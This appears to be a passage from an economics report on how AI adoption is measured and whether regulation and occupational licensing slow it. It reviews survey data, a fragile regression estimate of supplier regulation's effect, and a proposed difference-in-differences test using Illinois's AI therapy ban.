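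### What the adoption figures record

Measuring AI adoption is easier than measuring protection, but the available figures mostly record the use of AI tools. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of businesses about AI and publishes the results by sector and state. A law firm whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts as a user, and so would a firm whose software advised clients on its own.

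Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys 157,000 businesses with at least ten workers. It asks about particular AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text mining, so it can measure how widely a business uses AI as well as whether it does. The average share of firms using at least three of these technologies rose from around 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025. In 2025 it was above 20% in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, and below 10% in Italy, France, Greece, Latvia and Estonia. Computer services, publishing and telecoms were far ahead of other industries, while construction, hotels and restaurants were at or below 5%.

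One of Eurostat's categories combines AI that automates workflows with AI that assists in decision-making, roughly the two uses that must be distinguished here. A bank whose software rejects loan applications would give the same answer as one whose software makes suggestions to a loan officer.

Surveys of workers can reach the small practices that Eurostat omits. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national shares ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. The study found no clearly detectable effect on the mix of tasks that workers reported doing. The interviews were early, and workers might not notice small changes, but the result suggests that people can start using AI well before it takes over any of their work.

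The companies that make AI systems have the most detailed data on how people use them. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, described earlier, gives more weight to tasks that Claude completes alone than to tasks it helps with. Companies can also break down usage by location. But a company usually sees only the request and has to guess who sent it. Someone in Ohio who asks a chatbot to check a lease could be a lawyer or a tenant who hasn't hired one. The law treats these two uses very differently, but a count of lease questions by state would combine them.

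### Regulation and AI in fifteen European countries

The most detailed statistical study of regulation and AI adoption is by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in August. They combined Eurostat's survey with data on skills, management, workers' ages and government policy for 15 EU countries and 24 industries. This gave them 1,400 observations from the 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 surveys.

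Their main measure of anticompetitive regulation is a "regulatory burden" that each industry bears through its suppliers. The idea is that strict rules on, say, electricity companies or accountants make their services dearer or worse for everyone who buys them. A firm with costlier inputs and less competition may then have less money for AI, or less reason to bother with it. The formula is:

regulatory burden on an industry = the sum, over its regulated suppliers, of (purchases from the supplier ÷ the industry's own output) × (the supplier's regulation score)

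The supplying industries are energy, transport, communications, retail and professional services such as law and accounting. The scores come from the OECD for 2018, before the AI boom. The purchase shares come from American data for 2015, so a European country's own rules cannot have influenced them.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. It compares the furniture and legal industries in a country with only three regulated suppliers.

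| Supplier | Regulation score | Furniture makers' purchases per €1 of output | Law firms' purchases per €1 of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 | €0.05 | €0.01 |
| Telecoms | 1 | €0.02 | €0.03 |
| Professional services | 4 | €0.03 | €0.10, counted as zero |

The furniture makers' burden is 0.05 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 4, or 0.24. The law firms' burden is 0.01 × 2 + 0.03 × 1, or 0.05. The formula leaves out what an industry buys from itself, so the strict rules on lawyers raise the burden of furniture makers but not of law firms.

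Suppose the country cuts its score for professional services from 4 to 1. The furniture makers' burden falls to 0.15, and the law firms' burden stays at 0.05. Cutting the energy score from 2 to 0.2 instead would have lowered the furniture makers' burden by the same amount. A high burden can therefore come entirely from electricity and phone companies, which have little to do with protected middlemen.

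The study therefore tests whether regulation of an industry's suppliers is associated with slower AI adoption by their customers. The licensing argument is a related claim, that rules on lawyers slow AI in legal work. Either claim could be true without the other.

### How large the effect is

Cette and colleagues controlled for differences between countries, industries and years that affect all firms alike. In effect, they tested whether an industry with heavily regulated suppliers uses less AI than expected, given the general level of AI use in its country and industry. The table shows how some of their factors relate to the share of firms using at least three AI technologies. The last column is each coefficient multiplied by 11.03 percentage points, the standard deviation of that share.

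| One standard deviation more of | Coefficient | Change in share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Computer training and specialists | +0.195 | +2.2 points |
| Organisational capital (mainly management skill) | +0.180 | +2.0 points |
| Workers aged 25–49 | +0.095 | +1.0 point |
| Regulatory burden from suppliers | −0.083 | −0.9 points |
| Obstacles that firms report | −0.135 | −1.5 points |

A fall of 0.9 points is noticeable, about an eighth of the 7.6% average share over the period. The range of uncertainty runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 0.1. The link was a little clearer (−0.104) for an overall index of the seven technologies that Eurostat surveyed throughout the period. There was no detectable link with the share of firms using no AI. If supplier regulation matters, it seems to affect how many kinds of AI a firm uses more than whether it starts using AI.

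A whole standard deviation probably also overstates the difference in burden between comparable firms. Much of the variation in burden exists because some industries buy more energy or telecoms than others wherever they are, and the study's adjustments remove that part. In the invented example, the large cut in the score for professional services lowered the furniture makers' burden by 0.09, or 85% of a standard deviation. By the study's estimate, that cut would raise the share of furniture makers with three or more technologies by about 0.8 percentage points.

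The result is also fragile. In 2025, the year with the highest adoption, the estimate was −0.112 but so imprecise that it could easily have been zero. Dropping one industry at a time usually changed little, but without oil refining the coefficient shrank from −0.083 to −0.020, which is about 0.2 points and not statistically different from zero. Cette and colleagues describe their results as robust to leaving out single industries, which is true for computer skills but not for this coefficient. Leaving out oil refining also cut the coefficient on organisational capital by more than half, from 0.180 to 0.082. A small country may have only a handful of refineries, so one or two firms could move its figure a long way.

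When the researchers dropped professional services, the coefficient grew to −0.112, so the estimate does not depend on lawyers, accountants and architects. The formula sets these professions' own rules to zero, and citing the study as evidence about them would be a mistake. The 24 industries also exclude finance, real estate, health and education, four of the sectors where licensing is most likely to matter.

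The main analysis uses regulation scores from a single year, so the four survey years don't provide a before-and-after comparison. The coefficient was similar (−0.101) in a variant that let the scores change over time. But most of the evidence comes from differences between countries, and strictly regulated countries may differ in other ways that affect some industries more than others.

Employment law had a stronger and steadier link with AI adoption than supplier regulation did. Strict rules on hiring and firing were associated with less AI adoption in industries with high staff turnover, both over the whole period and in 2025. The coefficient on the share of firms using three or more technologies was −0.541. It is not directly comparable with the coefficients in the table because it applies to a country's rules multiplied by an industry's turnover. The result still suggests that forecasters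 should consider how easily firms can reorganise their staff as well as who holds a licence.

Rules for digital markets, such as those on large online platforms, were also associated with less AI adoption. The researchers call this result tentative because the countries' scores were so similar. When they averaged the scores over 2018–2023, the link with using three or more technologies roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

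When Eurostat asks firms why they do not use AI, their answers point more to skills than to law. In 2025 the reasons most clearly linked to low adoption were practical, such as a lack of expertise, poor data and incompatible systems. In earlier years, legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy mattered more. These answers could understate the effect of licensing law on delegation, because a firm that had not thought of letting software advise clients would not report the law as an obstacle.

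### What professionals say about their own rules

For the European Commission's *Study on the impact of regulatory environment on digital automation* (2021), consultants surveyed 8,157 architects, engineers, accountants and lawyers in 12 EU countries in August and September 2020. They asked how far along respondents were with digital automation and how much various rules of their own profession stood in the way. Of the respondents, 71% were self-employed, and most such practices would be too small to be included in Eurostat's survey.

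Professionals who saw the rules as a greater obstacle were less likely to have started automating. Lawyers who had not started tended to blame rules that reserve legal tasks for lawyers. For accountants, the clearest obstacle was qualification requirements, and for architects it was compulsory insurance, fee rules and membership of a professional body. The results for engineers were weak.

Among professionals who had started automating, the pattern reversed, and those who had automated more reported greater obstacles from regulation. The consultants suggest that people who automate more run into the rules more often and so notice them. That is plausible, but it casts some doubt on the first result. If a person's view of the rules depends on how much they have automated, it is a poor measure of how strict the rules are.

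Legal restrictions can be compared with automation more directly, though only roughly. Lawyers had reserved tasks in all 12 countries and were the most tightly restricted of the four professions. Accountants had reserved tasks in seven. Accountants scored highest on the study's index of automation, at 2.36, which fits the theory that stricter licensing goes with less automation. But lawyers came second at 2.11, almost level with engineers at 2.10 and ahead of architects at 2.04, although they would be last if the theory held.

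The index measures mostly tool use, because respondents had most often automated invoicing and payments, which no licensing law reserves for lawyers. In interviews, accountants and architects regarded online providers as direct competitors, while lawyers and engineers saw them as complementary. The lawyers' view is what one would expect if the law kept online firms out of their core work. However, there were few interviews, and the survey took place two years before ChatGPT's release.

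Survey respondents also rated general obstacles from 1 to 5. Cost came first at 3.64 and a shortage of skills second at 3.51. Regulation, with data protection as the example, was fifth of eight at 3.30. Cette and colleagues found a similar order for 2025, except that cost mattered less, perhaps because firms can now try AI tools cheaply.

### What happened when countries loosened the rules

Reforms offer better evidence than comparisons at a single date. *Regulation and growth reloaded* (Andrews and Égert, 2026) studied changes to the regulation of retail trade and professional services in 15 OECD countries between 1998 and 2023. Like Cette and colleagues, Andrews and Égert weighted the regulation of each supplying industry by how much other industries buy from it. But they left out energy and telecoms, so their measure more closely reflects the protection of middlemen.

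By one estimate, past reforms of professional services raised productivity in more than 20 customer industries by a total of 1.5% over 25 years, or about 0.06% a year. The corresponding estimate for retail reforms is 1%. Most of the gain came in countries that reformed a lot, such as Italy, Spain and Belgium. Countries with light regulation from the start gained little, as one would expect if the reforms were the cause.

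Network industries seem to have mattered more. *Regulation and Growth*, by Andrews, Égert and colleagues, estimates that deregulating energy, transport and communications raised productivity across the economy by around 5% between 1980 and 2023. The two periods differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that a burden score built from all these suppliers will partly reflect electricity and phone companies.

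Neither study measured AI, and productivity can rise without new technology, for example because lawyers charge less. Andrews and Égert found little effect on investment. Reform could still have led customers to buy new technology, because firms often pay for software by subscription and record it as a running cost, which investment figures could miss.

Zona Mattioli and Borowiecki (2025), in *Product market regulation and services productivity in the European Union*, come a little closer to measuring the spread of technology by studying European subsidiaries of American companies from 2000 to 2021. When the American parent became more productive, the subsidiary usually did too, but less so where regulation was stricter. Much of today's AI also reaches Europe from American companies, so a reasonable guess from older technologies is that strict regulation could limit how much firms gain from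 AI as well as how many adopt it.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing a list of licensed jobs directly with a survey of AI use could easily give the wrong sign for licensing's effect, because licensed workers include many lawyers, doctors and accountants, whose jobs involve a lot of reading and writing. Henseke found that a job's exposure to AI strongly predicts whether workers use AI, and that the link is stronger for workers with degrees.

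The table is invented. It has 1,000 licensed and 1,000 unlicensed workers, and it assumes that licensing reduces AI use.

| | Licensed workers | Share using AI | Unlicensed workers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure jobs | 800 | 40% | 200 | 50% |
| Low-exposure jobs | 200 | 5% | 800 | 10% |
| All jobs | 1,000 | 33% | 1,000 | 18% |

Licensed workers use AI less than unlicensed workers in both kinds of job, but they use it nearly twice as much overall because four-fifths of them are in jobs where AI is useful, compared with only a fifth of unlicensed workers. The last row alone would therefore give the false impression that licences speed up AI adoption.

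Comparing jobs with the same exposure removes this problem, but states also tend to license riskier work, where people would be careful with AI anyway. Comparing healthcare with programming would therefore exaggerate the effect of licensing. Comparisons between states could have the same bias, because a state with many hospitals will have more licence holders and a different mix of AI uses than one with many software firms.

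Even a perfect comparison of usage would miss a licensing law that let people use AI as a tool but barred them from delegating work to it. Backman and Makridis's scores don't fill this gap, because they came from AI models rather than firms.

### A better test

A more convincing study would follow one occupation in states with different rules, before and after one of them changed its law. Because the work is the same everywhere, its difficulty and the harm from mistakes would be similar across states. The study would measure how much of the work is delegated to AI.

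Researchers could study the effect of Illinois's ban on AI therapy by counting the residents who use a therapy app without a clinician in Illinois and in neighbouring states, before and after August 2025. The figures in this table are invented.

| Users per 1,000 adults | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the ban | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| Neighbouring states | 10 | 16 | +6 |

Use fell by 7 users per 1,000 adults in the state with the ban and rose by about 6 in neighbouring states. Without the law, use in the state would probably have risen by the same amount as next door, so the estimated effect is −7 − 6, or −13 users per 1,000 adults. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The change in the state alone would give −7, and the gap with its neighbours at the later date would give −11.

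The researchers would also need to count people who used a general chatbot for the same purpose. If 8 of those 13 had switched to ChatGPT, the ban would have reduced delegation by 5 and moved the other 8 to software not designed for therapy. App companies have data only on their own customers, so counting these people would require a survey of residents.

Illinois still lets therapists use AI for notes, which helps test the law's effect. If note-taking software had spread equally fast on both sides of the border while use of therapy apps fell only in Illinois, the law would be the likely cause. If both had fallen behind in Illinois, the cause might be something else about the state, or the law might have made therapists wary of AI in general.

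One state is not enough, however. Illinois has five land neighbours, so even if its law had no effect, it would have the largest fall of the six about one time in six by chance. More states would have to pass such laws before the result could be persuasive. Researchers would also have to check that the states had similar trends before the laws passed, because legislators often respond to a threat. If chatbot use was already growing fastest in the states that banned chatbots first, comparing them with slower states would be misleading.

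A firm might also withdraw from every state if complying with different state laws cost too much. Its customers in Indiana would then lose the app because of Illinois's law. The comparison would show no difference between the two states, understating the effect of a law that had reached beyond Illinois.

Prescription renewals would allow a test in the other direction, since Utah has loosened its rule and most states have not. The task is nearly identical everywhere, and pharmacies record every renewal. But in August 2026 physicians were still approving all of Doctronic's renewals, so Utah had no delegation either. A study done then would have correctly found that waiving the licensing rule had produced no delegation, though that result would be a poor guide to what happens if Utah lets the later phases begin.

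For the same reason, researchers should measure delegation by degree rather than as present or absent. They could record how many minutes a licensed person spends on each case, which might fall substantially with no change in the law.

The same method would suit car sales. Washington state began allowing Rivian and Lucid to sell directly to buyers in 2026, while Ohio and Louisiana still did not. A researcher could record whether a manufacturer's software completes the sale in each state and what buyers pay. These rules protect firms rather than licensed workers, so a study based on licence counts would miss them.

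### A separate claim about displaced workers

People sometimes also use licensing figures to argue that licences will make it harder for workers who lose their jobs to AI to find new ones. A bookkeeper whose employer switches to software may want to become an electrician or a nurse, but training and exam requirements will delay that and may put some people off. Licences often don't carry over between states, which makes it harder to move for work.

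This claim is about what happens after AI adoption. It could be true even if licensing did not slow adoption, because licensing mostly delays people entering trades that AI has not disrupted. Offices in a state might adopt AI quickly, since few of their workers need licences, while office workers who want to move into hospital jobs wait a long time for a licence.

The existing indices are much better suited to this question because they measure the years of training and exam fees that a displaced worker faces. Studying it would require a separate outcome measure, such as how long people who lost jobs in heavily automated occupations take to find work in states with stricter and looser entry rules. A strong result would be a reason to reform entry requirements, but it would not help predict which states will let software renew prescriptions.
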